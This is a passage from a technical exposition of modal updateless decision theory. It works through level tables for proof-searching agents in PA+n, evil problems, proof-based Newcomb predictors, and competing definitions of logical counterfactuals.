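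The formulas of this problem have depth 2, so the general result promises success only from PA+2 on. PA+1 does not prove that every agent that takes action 2 gets the best outcome, since that fails at level 1. It proves only that the *new agent* gets the best outcome if it takes action 2, and this depends on the agent's not taking action 2 at level 1. If we reverse the search order, the agent does take action 2 there:

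| Level | First conditional that counts as provable in PA+1 | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a₂ → u₁ | 2 | best |
| 1 | a₂ → u₁ | 2 | second-best |
| 2 | a₁ → u₁ | 1 | second-best |
| 3 | a₂ → u₂ | 2 | best |
| 4 | a₁ → u₂ | 1 | second-best |
| 5 | a₁ → u₂ | 1 | second-best |

At level 3, this agent takes the right action, action 2, but for the wrong reason. It has a proof that action 2 leads to the second-best outcome. Getting the best outcome refutes that conditional, so the agent switches to action 1 and stays there. With PA+2, where level 1 doesn't count either, the agent gets the best outcome in both search orders.

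### No version succeeds everywhere

The theorem shows that for every fair problem there is an n such that modal UDT with PA+n gets the best outcome. No single n works for every fair problem, because modal UDT with PA+n is itself a modal decision theory and so has an evil problem of its own.

With two actions, two outcomes and action 1 first, we can calculate how each version does in the evil problems of the others. In its own evil problem, the version with PA+n takes action 1 at levels 0 to n, action 2 at level n + 1, and action 1 from then on. The other versions get the following outcomes in reality:

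| Agent searches in | Evil problem for PA | for PA+1 | for PA+2 | for PA+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | second-best | second-best | second-best | second-best |
| PA+1 | best | second-best | second-best | second-best |
| PA+2 | best | best | second-best | second-best |
| PA+3 | best | best | best | second-best |

Each version of modal UDT succeeds on the evil problems for weaker versions and fails on the other evil problems, so each new axiom lets it solve only one more.

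An agent that used all the consistency axioms at once, by searching for proofs in the union PA+ω of all the theories PA+n, would get the best outcome in every provably extensional modal problem, because PA+ω proves every true closed formula. This is compatible with the existence of evil problems, because provability in PA+ω can't be expressed in GL, so neither the agent nor its evil problem belongs to the modal framework. If we enlarged the framework to include such agents, it would also include their evil problems.

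Another idea is to let the agent add axioms as it goes. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes "escalating" modal UDT, which moves to the next consistency axiom each time it fails to find a proof. A comment on the post explains that the later searches use theories that prove the earlier theories consistent, and these can therefore prove that the earlier searches failed.

But escalation can add an axiom too late. Suppose an escalating agent in the world that rewards the consistency of PA starts with PA and tries action 1 first. It tests a₁ → u₁ in PA, and the test fails. By the time it has the axiom ¬□⊥, it is testing a₂ → u₁, and it never returns to a₁ → u₁. Calculating level by level, we find that it takes action 1 at level 0, action 2 at level 1, action 1 at level 2, and action 2 from then on, so it gets the worse outcome. A commenter on *Third-person counterfactuals* proposed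 starting over in PA+1 if PA cannot determine the outcome of an action, then in PA+2, and so on up to some limit. The commenter hoped that such agents would come closer to optimal as the limit increased, but left the question open.

### Other agents and fair worlds

In the theorem, "best" means that no other agent would get a better outcome in the same problem, not that modal UDT would have done worse by acting differently. In its own evil problem, for example, PA-based modal UDT could not have done better by acting differently, but it still does worse than the constant agent c₂.

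The theorem also requires a fair problem, because step 2 of the proof replaces modal UDT with a constant agent that takes the same action. If the outcome depends on what PA proves about the agent, the two agents can get different outcomes, and modal UDT can no longer infer its own outcome from an axiom about constant agents.

It is sufficient, however, if fairness follows from a true axiom. The previous section mentioned a world that gives the best outcome to agents that take action 1 and, if PA+1 is inconsistent, also to agents that PA proves take action 1. As a formula, this is

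P₁(a) = a₁ ∨ (□□⊥ ∧ □a₁).

PA cannot prove that the second part never applies, but PA+2 has ¬□□⊥ as an axiom, so it proves P₁(a) ↔ a₁. Both uses of extensionality in the proof are then valid, and modal UDT with PA+2 gets the best outcome. If we remove □□⊥ from the formula, the action still determines the outcome in reality, because PA proves only true sentences. But no PA+n proves that it does for every agent. For example, an agent with A₁ = □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ takes action 2 at level n + 1, which PA+n doesn't rule out. It still gets the best outcome there, because A₁ holds at every lower level. The constant agent c₂ also takes action 2 at that level but gets the second-best outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this problem, but modal UDT still gets the best outcome because PA proves a₁ → u₁.

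## Worlds that respond to what can be proved about the agent

A world can predict the agent instead of running it, by checking whether PA proves that the agent takes a certain action. The optimality theorem covers worlds that only run the agent. LaVictoire considered these the true one-player games, since the agent reasons about the world and not the other way around. He found that the theorem fails for worlds that make even the simplest predictions.

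### Two worlds that no modal decision theory wins together

Take two actions and two outcomes. The first world gives the better outcome if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the second gives it if PA proves that the agent takes action 2:

- first world: P₁(a) = □a₁
- second world: P₁(a) = □a₂

The first is Fallenstein's example of an unfair problem. Because PA can prove what a constant agent does, an agent that always takes action 1 gets the better outcome in the first world, and one that always takes action 2 gets it in the second. LaVictoire proved that no modal decision theory gets the better outcome in both worlds.

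The proof uses the action taken at level 0. A decision theory mentions outcomes only inside boxes, and every boxed formula holds at level 0, so the theory takes the same action there in every world. Suppose it takes action 1. Then a₂ fails at level 0, □a₂ fails at every later level, and the second world gives the worse outcome. If the theory takes action 2 at level 0, the first world gives the worse outcome for the same reason.

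LaVictoire's own proof reaches the same conclusion without using levels. If PA were inconsistent, every statement of the form □φ would be true, so PA proves "if □⊥, the theory takes the same action in both worlds". A theory that won in both worlds would provably take action 1 in one and action 2 in the other. PA would then prove that the two actions differ, and hence ¬□⊥, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

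Modal UDT, searching in PA and trying action 1 first, takes action 1 at every level in the first world and wins. In the second world it does this:

| Level | First conditional that counts as provable | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a₁ → u₁ | 1 | better |
| 1 | a₁ → u₁ | 1 | worse |
| 2 | a₂ → u₁ | 2 | worse |
| 3 | a₂ → u₂ | 2 | worse |
| 4 | a₂ → u₂ | 2 | worse |

In reality the agent takes action 2, but it still gets the worse outcome because the second world checks whether PA proves that the agent takes action 2. PA can't prove this, because the agent doesn't take action 2 at levels 0 and 1. Giving the agent extra axioms doesn't help. They change which earlier levels count in its search, but level 0 has no earlier levels, so the agent still takes action 1 there.

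The result depends on the agent learning about the world only through proofs. A() has the source code of U(), so a cruder program could compare that code with stored copies of the two worlds and return 1 for the first and 2 for the second. PA can prove what such a program returns, and the program would win in both worlds. But it would fail if someone rewrote either world as different but equivalent code, and the agent searches for proofs in order to handle such rewrites.

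### Giving the predictor more axioms

The problem may be that the predictor can't prove PA consistent. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers the same two worlds with PA+100 in place of PA. The last step of LaVictoire's proof then fails, because PA+100 proves ¬□⊥. The commenter concluded that an agent can win both worlds by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. The comment also generalises this to N actions, where each action has a world that rewards the agent if PA+M proves that it takes that action. Some decision theory should then win all N worlds if and only if M is at least N − 1.

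This is wrong, even for two actions. The predictions are now □(¬□ᴹ⊥ → a₁) and □(¬□ᴹ⊥ → a₂). Both hold at levels 0 to M whatever the agent does, because ¬□ᴹ⊥ is false at every level below M. Both worlds therefore give the better outcome at all these levels, so the agent cannot tell them apart and acts the same in both at every level up to M. But PA+M counts level M, so the agent must take action 1 at that level to win the first world and action 2 to win the second.

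LaVictoire's proof needs only a small repair. The theory takes the same action in both worlds whenever PA+M is inconsistent, not only when PA is, so if a theory won in both worlds, PA+M could prove its own consistency. With N actions, a decision theory still wins in at most one of the N worlds, however large M is.

The commenter's agent does work if the prizes differ. Suppose there are three outcomes, and both worlds give the worst if the prediction fails. If it succeeds, the first world gives the best outcome and the second gives the second-best. Let the agent take action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome occurs, and action 2 otherwise. In the first world it takes action 1 at every level. In the second it takes action 1 at level 0, gets the second-best outcome there, and so takes action 2 from level 1 on. A predictor that uses PA counts level 0 and withholds the prize, while one that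 uses PA+1 ignores that level and awards it. So more axioms help the predictor recognise an agent that needs a few levels to find out which world it is in, provided the worlds differ in a way the agent can detect.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that needs a proof

In the versions of Newcomb's problem solved so far, the predictor ran the agent or a copy of it. Now let it put the million in the closed box exactly if PA proves that the agent takes only that box. (FairBot, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Barasz and colleagues studied, treats its opponent by the same rule.) Write a₁ for taking only the closed box and a₂ for taking both. The four payoffs are:

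| Payoff | Formula |
|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | □a₁ ∧ a₂ |
| $1,000,000 | □a₁ ∧ a₁ |
| $1,000 | ¬□a₁ ∧ a₂ |
| $0 | ¬□a₁ ∧ a₁ |

PA is sound, so no agent can get $1,001,000. An agent that always takes only the closed box gets $1,000,000, which is the most any agent can get.

Fallenstein and Soares ran this problem through their evaluator in February 2015. *A primer on provability logic* had left open whether the evaluator's method would work for UDT, and they had written the extension quickly and asked others to check it. The evaluator's output was that modal UDT takes its default action, whatever that is, and a corrected proof by hand gave the same result.

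The levels bear this out if the agent searches in PA and tries the closed box first:

| Level | First conditional that counts as provable | Action | Closed box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed box only → $1,001,000 | closed box only | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | both boxes → $1,001,000 | both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | both boxes → $1,001,000 | both boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | closed box only → $1,000,000 | closed box only | empty | $0 |
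| 4 | none | default | empty | $1,000 or $0 |

The agent goes wrong at level 1. It tries both boxes because taking the closed box, though it worked at level 0, yielded $1,000 less than the best payoff on the list. The closed box is still full at level 1, because the predictor can use only level 0, but it is empty from level 2 on. By level 4 each action has had two different payoffs, so no conditional is provable and the agent takes its default action. If the default is to take both boxes, the agent gets $1,000. If the default is to take only the closed box, the agent does what the predictor rewards but gets nothing, because PA cannot prove that it does so.

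An agent that tries both boxes first never reaches its default:

| Level | First conditional that counts as provable | Action | Closed box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both boxes → $1,001,000 | both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | both boxes → $1,001,000 | both boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 2 | closed box only → $1,001,000 | closed box only | empty | $0 |
| 3 | closed box only → $0 | closed box only | empty | $0 |
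| 4 | closed box only → $0 | closed box only | empty | $0 |

So Fallenstein and Soares's result appears to depend on the search order. This second agent takes only the closed box, whatever its default is, because PA proves that doing so gets it nothing. PA has no competing proof about taking both boxes, because that action yielded $1,001,000 at level 0 and $1,000 at level 1.

That particular absurdity arises because the agent looks for exact payoffs. If it looks for lower bounds instead, as Demski suggested, PA proves that taking both boxes yields at least $1,000, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 in either search order. Adding axioms also leads the agent that tries both boxes first to take them and get $1,000, because in PA+1 or anything stronger, level 0 no longer counts and "both boxes → $1,000" becomes provable. Adding axioms doesn't help the agent that tries the closed box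 first. With PA+n, it takes the closed box at levels 0 to n. The same four steps that the first table shows from level 1 on then follow, ending in the default.

None of these agents wins the million. To win it, an agent has to take only the closed box at every level, and the extra $1,000 in the open box prevents this. If the open box were empty, the problem would reduce to LaVictoire's first world, where modal UDT wins if it tries action 1 first. With even one cent in the open box, modal UDT would fail again, because it uses only the ranking of the payoffs.

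A less ambitious agent does better. Let it ask one question, whether PA proves "if I take only the closed box, the box is full", and take only the closed box if the answer is yes and both boxes otherwise. Its definition is

a₁ ↔ □(a₁ → □a₁).

By Slepnev's formula for agents of this form, a₁ is equivalent to □□a₁. It follows that a₁ is true at every level, so a₁ = ⊤ and the agent gets the million. The agent succeeds because it never checks whether it could get more by taking both boxes.

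### When the predictor finds no proof

The predictor above leaves the box empty unless PA proves that the agent takes only the closed box. It could equally well fill the box unless PA proves that the agent takes both boxes. The two rules agree about constant agents, but they disagree about the many agents for which PA proves neither statement.

Under the second rule, the closed box is full exactly if ¬□a₂. For modal UDT searching in PA and trying the closed box first, the levels are:

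| Level | Action | Closed box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed box only | empty | $0 |
| 1 | both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 3 | both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |

Now the agent gets the payoff that was impossible before. It takes only the closed box at level 0, so PA can never prove that it takes both, and at every later level it takes both boxes with the closed box full. If the agent tries both boxes first, it takes both at levels 0 and 2, only the closed box at levels 1 and 3, and its default action from level 4 on. The closed box is full from level 2 on, so the agent ends up with $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, depending on the default.

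Decision theory deserves little credit for this result. The same low-level behaviour makes the agent unpredictable in both problems, and the designer of the world decides whether being unpredictable loses or earns the agent money.

### Escalating modal UDT

One might hope to fix this by strengthening the proof systems of both the agent and the world. Escalating modal UDT adds a consistency axiom after each failed search. In the version in *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, the first search uses PA+1, the second PA+2, and so on.

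LaVictoire had conjectured that such an agent gets along well with a much stronger predictor. Let the predictor use PA+m, where m is larger than the number of the agent's searches, and let the world be a simple function of the agent's action and the predictions. The conjecture had two parts:

1. The predictor is right, in that PA+m proves that the agent takes whichever action it takes.
2. The agent takes the action that is best on the assumption that the predictor is right.

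The post refutes both with worlds defined in a few lines. The worlds have two actions and payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, the agent tries action 1 first, and the predictor uses PA+100. The agent makes at most six searches, so PA+100 is far stronger than the conjecture requires.

The first counterexample pays 5 for action 2. Action 1 pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise. To get 10, an agent would have to take action 1 after PA+100 had proved that it wouldn't, and no agent can do that. So the first search, for a proof that action 1 yields 10, fails. The next two fail as well, and the fourth finds that action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 2, which is the right choice. But PA+100 does not prove that it does:

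| Level | Action | Does "PA+100 proves action 2" hold? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 1 | yes | 10 |
| 101 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 102 | 2 | no | 5 |
| 103 and up | 2 | no | 5 |

Up to level 100, the prediction holds vacuously, because provability in PA+100 does not depend on levels below 100. Action 1 therefore yields 10, and the agent keeps taking it. Level 100 is the first level that provability in PA+100 depends on, and the agent takes the wrong action there. The post's proof uses a model of PA+100 in which PA+100 is inconsistent, and level 100 corresponds to such a model.

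PA+102 proves that this agent takes action 2. But using PA+102 as the predictor wouldn't help, because the agent would then keep taking action 1 until level 103. The agent waits until the prediction is settled, so no theory PA+m can predict the agent when PA+m is itself the predictor, although PA+(m+2) always can.

In the second counterexample, action 2 again pays 5, but the payoffs for action 1 are the other way round. It pays 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 10 otherwise. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 10. The escalating agent does this:

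| Level | First search that succeeds | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 → 10, in PA+1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | action 1 → 10, in PA+1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | action 2 → 10, in PA+2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | action 1 → 5, in PA+3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 and up | action 2 → 5, in PA+4 | 2 | 5 |

The agent settles on action 2 long before level 100, so PA+100 proves that it takes action 2, and the predictor is right. The agent gets 5. It would have got 10 if it had taken action 1 and the predictor had been right about that too, so the second part of the conjecture fails.

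The first search should have succeeded. To prove that action 1 yields 10, the agent has to prove that PA+100 does not prove that the agent takes action 2, which requires proving that PA+100 is consistent. PA+1 is much too weak for this, and the later axioms again become available only after this search.

Ordinary modal UDT with PA+101 gets 10 here if it tries action 1 first. It takes action 1 at all levels up to 101, so by level 101, the first level that counts in its search, the prediction has already failed and action 1 pays 10. If it tries action 2 first, it gets only 5, with PA+101 or any stronger PA+n. It takes action 2 at levels 0 to n, where the prediction holds, and tries action 1 only at level n + 1, where action 1 still pays 0. In a fair problem, enough axioms make the search order irrelevant to the payoff, but here the order determines what the agent does at the low levels, and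 the predictor responds to that.

### Predictors that are always right

The post suggests instead giving the predictor every true Π₁ statement as an axiom. A statement is Π₁ if it has the form "every number passes this mechanical test". Every statement ¬□φ is Π₁, because it means that no number is the code of a proof of φ. The formulas for modal UDT's actions combine boxed statements using "and", "or" and "not". If one of these boxed statements is true, PA proves it, and if it is false, its negation is one of the new axioms. PA with these axioms therefore proves or disproves each boxed statement, and so proves which action the agent takes. No program can list the axioms, so this predictor needs more than an ordinary halting oracle.

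Return to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is always right in this way. PA can follow the argument just given, so it proves that if the agent takes only the closed box, the predictor foresees it and the box is full. The agent's search then goes as follows:

- No proof shows that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The agent would act on such a proof, and the predictor would be wrong.
- No proof shows that taking the closed box alone yields $1,001,000. That payoff requires taking both boxes, so PA would have proved that the agent does not take the closed box alone, and the agent would then do it.
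- For the same reason, no proof shows that taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000,000.
- PA does prove that taking the closed box alone yields $1,000,000, so the agent takes it and gets the million.

*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* reaches the same result by these steps, and then gives the agent the advantage instead. The agent has a second-level oracle, which determines whether a program halts when that program can use an ordinary halting oracle. The predictor has only an ordinary oracle and searches for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that the agent takes both boxes if the predictor predicts that it will take only the closed box, and also if the predictor predicts that it will take both. ZFC therefore proves that the agent takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty. The agent takes both and gets $1,000, so its greater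 power costs it $999,000.

A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that in such models the agent's formal system does not prove the predictor's system consistent. One could argue that the agent is therefore right to take both boxes, since it has no assurance that the predictor is any good. But the commenter was worried that the agent's system proves exactly one payoff for the action it rejects, and that this payoff looks wrong. The system proves that taking only the closed box yields $0 and does not prove that it yields $1,000,000. If it proved both, the conditionals would be recognisably spurious, and if it proved neither, the agent would at least have no opinion about the payoff.

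## What would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise

The agent with the second-level oracle takes both boxes and gets $1,000, whereas an agent that always took only the closed box would get $1,000,000. That doesn't settle whether the first agent made a mistake. If the closed box would have stayed empty whatever the first agent did, taking both boxes was the best it could do.

### Replacing the agent or changing its action

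Fallenstein distinguishes *physical* counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if we replaced the agent with a different program, from *logical* counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if the same program returned a different action. A deterministic program cannot return a different action, so a logical counterfactual about it has an impossible premise.

*Third-person counterfactuals* adds a distinction about who is asking. An agent deciding whether to do X considers a *first-person* counterfactual when it wonders what would happen if it did X. Someone who wonders whether another agent should have done X instead of Y considers a *third-person* counterfactual.

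Modal UDT tests first-person, logical conditionals. The optimality theorem is third-person and physical, because it compares modal UDT with constant agents. Fallenstein thought the logical comparison "seems to be what we really care about". The two comparisons can give different results, as in modal UDT's own evil problem, where a constant agent does better although modal UDT would have gained nothing by acting differently.

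### Judging any agent by proof search

In *A different angle on UDT*, Soares looks for a method that takes a description of a world and of an agent in it, and identifies the best action available to that agent, whatever its algorithm. This differs from the usual question in decision theory, which is what algorithm an agent should run. An agent could use the method to decide by applying it to itself. Soares and Fallenstein add that nobody needs to be able to run the method, because its purpose is to define what "the best available action" means.

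Soares's candidate, *global UDT*, runs the same search as modal UDT, but the agent in its conditionals can be any program. If that program is global UDT itself, applied to its own world by quining, the result is ordinary proof-based UDT.

This search gives good advice to the agent that runs it, but it can recommend the second-best action to a program that always returns the worst one. Soares explains that UDT avoids this error because predicting what UDT does requires assuming that PA is consistent, which a judge that reasons in PA can't prove.

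A judge that does know it can therefore give worse advice. Suppose modal UDT faces the five-and-ten problem and tries the five first. It takes the five at level 0 and the ten at every later level, so PA+1 proves that it doesn't take the five. A version of global UDT that searches in PA+1 and also tests the five first will find a proof of "if the agent takes the five, it gets 10". It recommends the five to an agent that correctly takes the ten. (Soares makes the same point about a judge that uses ZFC.)

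A commenter on Soares's post questioned whether there is always a right answer. In the commenter's example, the same constant program occurs in two places in a world. To work out what would happen if this program returned High, we could change one occurrence, the other, or both, each with a different result. The commenter saw no objective sense in which any of them is correct. Whether two CDT agents should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma would similarly depend on whether one thinks a player "could" act differently without its copy doing so.

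### A definition that can leave the question open

Fallenstein asked only what would have happened if the agent had taken a given action, and she wanted a method that could admit to having no answer. Let A be an agent and U the universe that contains it, both written as lists of closed formulas. By her definition, action i *leads to* outcome j if

GL ⊢ Aᵢ → Uⱼ and GL ⊬ ¬Aᵢ.

The second condition excludes spurious counterfactuals. To apply the definition, we look at the rows of the level table where the agent takes action i. There are three possibilities:

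- **One outcome.** All these rows have the same outcome j, and action i leads to j.
- **No provable outcome.** The rows have different outcomes, so PA proves no conditional of the form Aᵢ → Uⱼ. Fallenstein calls this having "ambiguous counterfactuals".
- **An action provably not taken.** There are no such rows. PA proves ¬Aᵢ and with it every conditional about the action, so there are "not enough counterfactuals".

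For the program that always returns Low, High and Med both fall under the third case, so the definition gives no answer for them, whereas global UDT gave a wrong one. Fallenstein found this reasonable. A universe is a list of closed formulas such as ⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤), and we can't tell from such a formula which symbols stand for the agent's action. We could go back to the decision problem, which has a slot for the action, and insert a different action, but that amounts to replacing the agent, which is the physical comparison again.

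### Informative universes

A pair of an agent and a universe is *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. In such a pair, the agent is *optimal* if no other action leads to a better outcome than the one it takes.

Modal UDT is optimal in this sense whenever the pair is fully informative. Let j be the best outcome that any action leads to, and let i be an action that leads to j.

1. PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, so the search stops at outcome j and action i at the latest.
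2. Suppose the search stopped at a better outcome j′ because of an action i′. Then PA would prove the conditional from i′ to j′. Since the pair is fully informative, PA doesn't prove that the agent rejects i′, so i′ would lead to j′. But j was the best outcome that any action leads to.
3. So the search stops at outcome j, and the agent takes an action that leads to j.

This leaves out some cases where modal UDT does well. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that tries the ten first provably doesn't take the five, so the five leads to no outcome and the pair is not fully informative. The agent still gets the most it could. Fallenstein calls a pair *sufficiently informative* if it is fully informative or if PA proves Aᵢ → U₁ for at least one action i. In the second case, an agent also counts as optimal if it gets the best outcome. Modal UDT always does, because its search stops while it is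 still testing the best outcome, and PA is sound.

Here is how the definitions apply to modal UDT, searching in PA, in some of the earlier worlds:

| World | Tried first | What each action leads to | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | the five | the five to 5, the ten to 10 | fully |
| Five-and-ten | the ten | the five: provably not taken; the ten to 10 | sufficiently |
| Reward for the consistency of PA | action 1 | action 1: ambiguous; action 2 to the worse outcome | no |
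| Modal UDT's own evil problem | action 1 | both to the second-best outcome | fully |

Fallenstein used the third world as an example of acceptable failure. She expected PA to prove no outcome for either action there, but with this search order it proves one for action 2. Her conclusion still holds, because modal UDT does badly in this world and the ambiguity about action 1 is a warning that it may.

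Only ambiguity can prevent a pair from being sufficiently informative. If PA proves that the agent rejects some action, it also proves that this action would yield the best outcome, so the weaker condition is met automatically. This makes the condition a poor standard for agents other than modal UDT. For example, a constant agent might be in a world where the second-best outcome occurs whatever the agent does. PA proves that the agent rejects the other action, so the pair is sufficiently informative, and the agent counts as suboptimal for missing an outcome that no action could have produced.

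Fallenstein called the optimality result rather trivial, because the definition of "leads to" is so close to what modal UDT tests. She wanted it mainly to prepare for a counterexample, a fully informative universe in which modal UDT seems to make the wrong choice.

### An altered five-and-ten problem

Action 2 always gives the middle one of three outcomes. Action 1 gives the best, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst:

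- P₁(a) = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
- P₂(a) = ¬a₁
- P₃(a) = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

PA proves only true sentences, so if an agent takes action 1, PA has no proof that it doesn't. Every agent that actually takes action 1 therefore gets the best outcome, and the worst never occurs. Action 1 looks like the obvious choice, but modal UDT, searching in PA and trying action 1 first, takes action 2:

| Level | □¬a₁ | First conditional that counts as provable | Action | Outcome |
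|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | a₁ → u₁ | 1 | worst |
| 1 | false | a₂ → u₁ | 2 | middle |
| 2 | false | a₂ → u₂ | 2 | middle |
| 3 | false | a₂ → u₂ | 2 | middle |

The agent takes action 1 in only one row, where the outcome is the worst, so action 1 leads to the worst outcome by Fallenstein's definition. Action 2 leads to the middle one. The pair is fully informative and modal UDT counts as optimal, so we cannot tell from the definition that something has gone wrong.

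Fallenstein proved this with Löb's theorem instead of a table. Let X be the formula A₁ → □¬A₁, which means "if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't". PA proves X if it proves □X → X, so we reason in PA, assume □X and A₁, and derive □¬A₁.

1. The worst outcome U₃ is equivalent to A₁ ∧ □¬A₁. Since X is provable, so is A₁ → U₃.
2. PA proves A₂ → U₂ from the definition of the world, so the search never gets past that test. The agent can therefore have taken action 1 only because A₁ → U₁ or A₁ → U₂ is provable.
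3. Only one outcome occurs. If action 1 provably implies the worst outcome and also provably implies another, then PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, which is □¬A₁.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, and hence A₁ → U₃.

The agent therefore takes action 2. If it took action 1, X would give a proof in PA that it didn't, so PA would prove something false. But PA doesn't prove ¬A₁, because such a proof would also yield A₁ → U₁, the first conditional on the agent's list, and the agent would then take action 1.

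### Why action 1 looks bad

PA counts as inconsistent at level 0, so it "proves" there that the agent doesn't take action 1. The agent takes action 1 only at this level. The definition therefore bases the outcome of action 1 on level 0, the only level at which the world penalizes that action.

Playing chicken has the same effect. Under that rule, the only imaginary situations in which the agent takes a bad-looking action may be those where it is "provable" that the agent doesn't take it. In most worlds this oddity doesn't affect the outcome, but Fallenstein built one where it does.

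Soares and Fallenstein argue that if PA can't rule out any of UDT's actions, UDT finds only proofs of "genuine implications". In the altered problem PA can't rule out either action, so by that standard "if the agent takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome" is a genuine implication.

This problem affects every agent, not just modal UDT. Suppose PA proves A₁ → U₁ for some agent in this world. Then PA proves A₁ → ¬□¬A₁, or equivalently □¬A₁ → ¬A₁, so by Löb's theorem it proves ¬A₁. PA can therefore prove that action 1 yields the best outcome only for agents that provably never take it, and there is no agent for which action 1 "leads to" the best outcome. Even for the constant agent that always takes action 1 and gets the best outcome, the result is ambiguous under the definition, because the outcome is worst at level 0 and best at all later levels.

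Sam Eisenstat constructed a similar example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. Eisenstat considered the defence that counterfactuals are relative to a state of knowledge. An agent that reasons in PA doesn't know that PA is consistent, so it may think of its action as controlling whether PA is consistent. But ignorance should leave the agent without an opinion about what action 1 would yield, whereas PA gives a definite answer that is wrong.

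### Stronger proof systems

Fallenstein's remarks about stronger systems conflict. She first writes that modal UDT also takes action 2 when it uses a proof system stronger than PA, and later that her proof works only for PA. Working through the levels shows that the answer depends on the search order. With ¬□⊥ as an additional axiom, level 0 no longer counts in the agent's search:

| Level | Action 1 tried first | Outcome | Action 2 tried first | Outcome |
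|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | worst | 2 | middle |
| 1 | 1 | best | 2 | middle |
| 2 | 1 | best | 1 | worst |
| 3 | 1 | best | 2 | middle |
| 4 | 1 | best | 2 | middle |

In Fallenstein's order, with action 1 first, the axiom is enough for the agent to get the best outcome. The agent takes action 1 at level 0, so "the agent doesn't take action 1" no longer counts as provable at level 1. The later remark is therefore the correct one for her agent.

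In the reverse order, no consistency axiom helps. With PA+n, the agent takes action 2 at levels 0 to n and tries action 1 at level n + 1. At that level, PA counts as having proved that the agent wouldn't take action 1, since the agent hasn't taken it at any lower level. The agent gets the worst outcome and takes action 2 at every level after that.

The optimality theorem does not rule out this failure, because it covers only provably extensional problems and, as Fallenstein correctly guessed, the altered problem is not one of them. At level 1, the constant agent (⊤, ⊥) and the agent (¬□⊥, □⊥) both take action 1, but the first gets the best outcome and the second gets the worst. In reality, the action alone determines the outcome for every agent. So modal UDT can fail with every PA+n on a problem that is in fact fair, if no PA+n can prove that it is fair.

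Even when action 1 comes first, we can build a matching problem for each stronger system, in which the world uses the same system as the agent. We replace □¬a₁ with □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → ¬a₁), so that action 1 gives the worst outcome if PA+n proves that the agent doesn't take it. Modal UDT with PA+n then takes action 1 and gets the worst outcome at levels 0 to n, and takes action 2 from level n + 1 on. By the definition, action 1 again leads to the worst outcome. An agent with one more consistency axiom than the world gets the best outcome, but it has a matching problem of its own.

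### Allowing true axioms in the definition

Since modal UDT sometimes needs extra axioms, the definition might need them too. A comment on *Third-person counterfactuals* suggests that action i should lead to outcome j if there is a true closed formula φ such that

GL ⊢ φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ) and GL ⊬ φ → ¬Aᵢ.

Restricting φ to the consistency axioms ¬□ⁿ⊥ changes the definition, although the reply to this comment states that considering these axioms is sufficient. The world that rewards the consistency of PA is a counterexample. In that world, modal UDT, trying action 1 first, takes action 1 only at level 0, where the outcome is worse, and at level 2, where it is better. The axiom ¬□⊥ excludes level 0, so action 1 leads to the better outcome. The formula □□⊥ ∨ ¬□□□⊥ is also true, and it fails only at level 2. If we use it as φ, action 1 leads to the worse outcome, so with arbitrary true axioms, one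 action can lead to two different outcomes.

Consistency axioms can't conflict in this way, because they only remove levels from the bottom. If all remaining rows with action i have outcome j, removing more rows can't introduce a different outcome. For an action the agent doesn't take in reality, the answer is the outcome at the highest level where the agent takes it, and for the action it does take, the answer is the actual outcome.

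This version removes all ambiguity, and it correctly shows modal UDT's mistake in the world that rewards consistency, where the agent takes action 2 even though action 1 leads to the better outcome. But an action that the agent doesn't take at any level still leads to no outcome.

It also gives the same wrong answer in the altered five-and-ten problem. PA-based modal UDT, trying action 1 first, takes action 1 only at level 0, so every φ that doesn't rule out action 1 must hold at level 0, where the outcome is the worst. Having the agent start over in PA+1 whenever PA leaves the outcome of some action open wouldn't help, because PA leaves no outcome open in this problem and the agent would never move on to PA+1.

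### Short proofs from impossible premises

LaVictoire tried a different approach, based on proof length, in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. To judge an action that an agent doesn't take, we assume that the agent takes it and add enough consistency axioms to prove that the agent doesn't. These premises are inconsistent, so they imply everything, but some conclusions have much shorter proofs than others. LaVictoire assigns each statement a value between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the statement has a short proof from the premises and its negation has only much longer ones. He conjectured that for modal agents in modal universes, the conditionals with high values are the correct counterfactuals.

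This seems to give the right answer in the altered five-and-ten problem. Assume that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take action 1, the agent's first test would succeed, so PA would also prove that the agent does take it, making PA inconsistent. So PA has no such proof, and action 1 yields the best outcome. The argument for the worst outcome is longer because it needs Löb's theorem.

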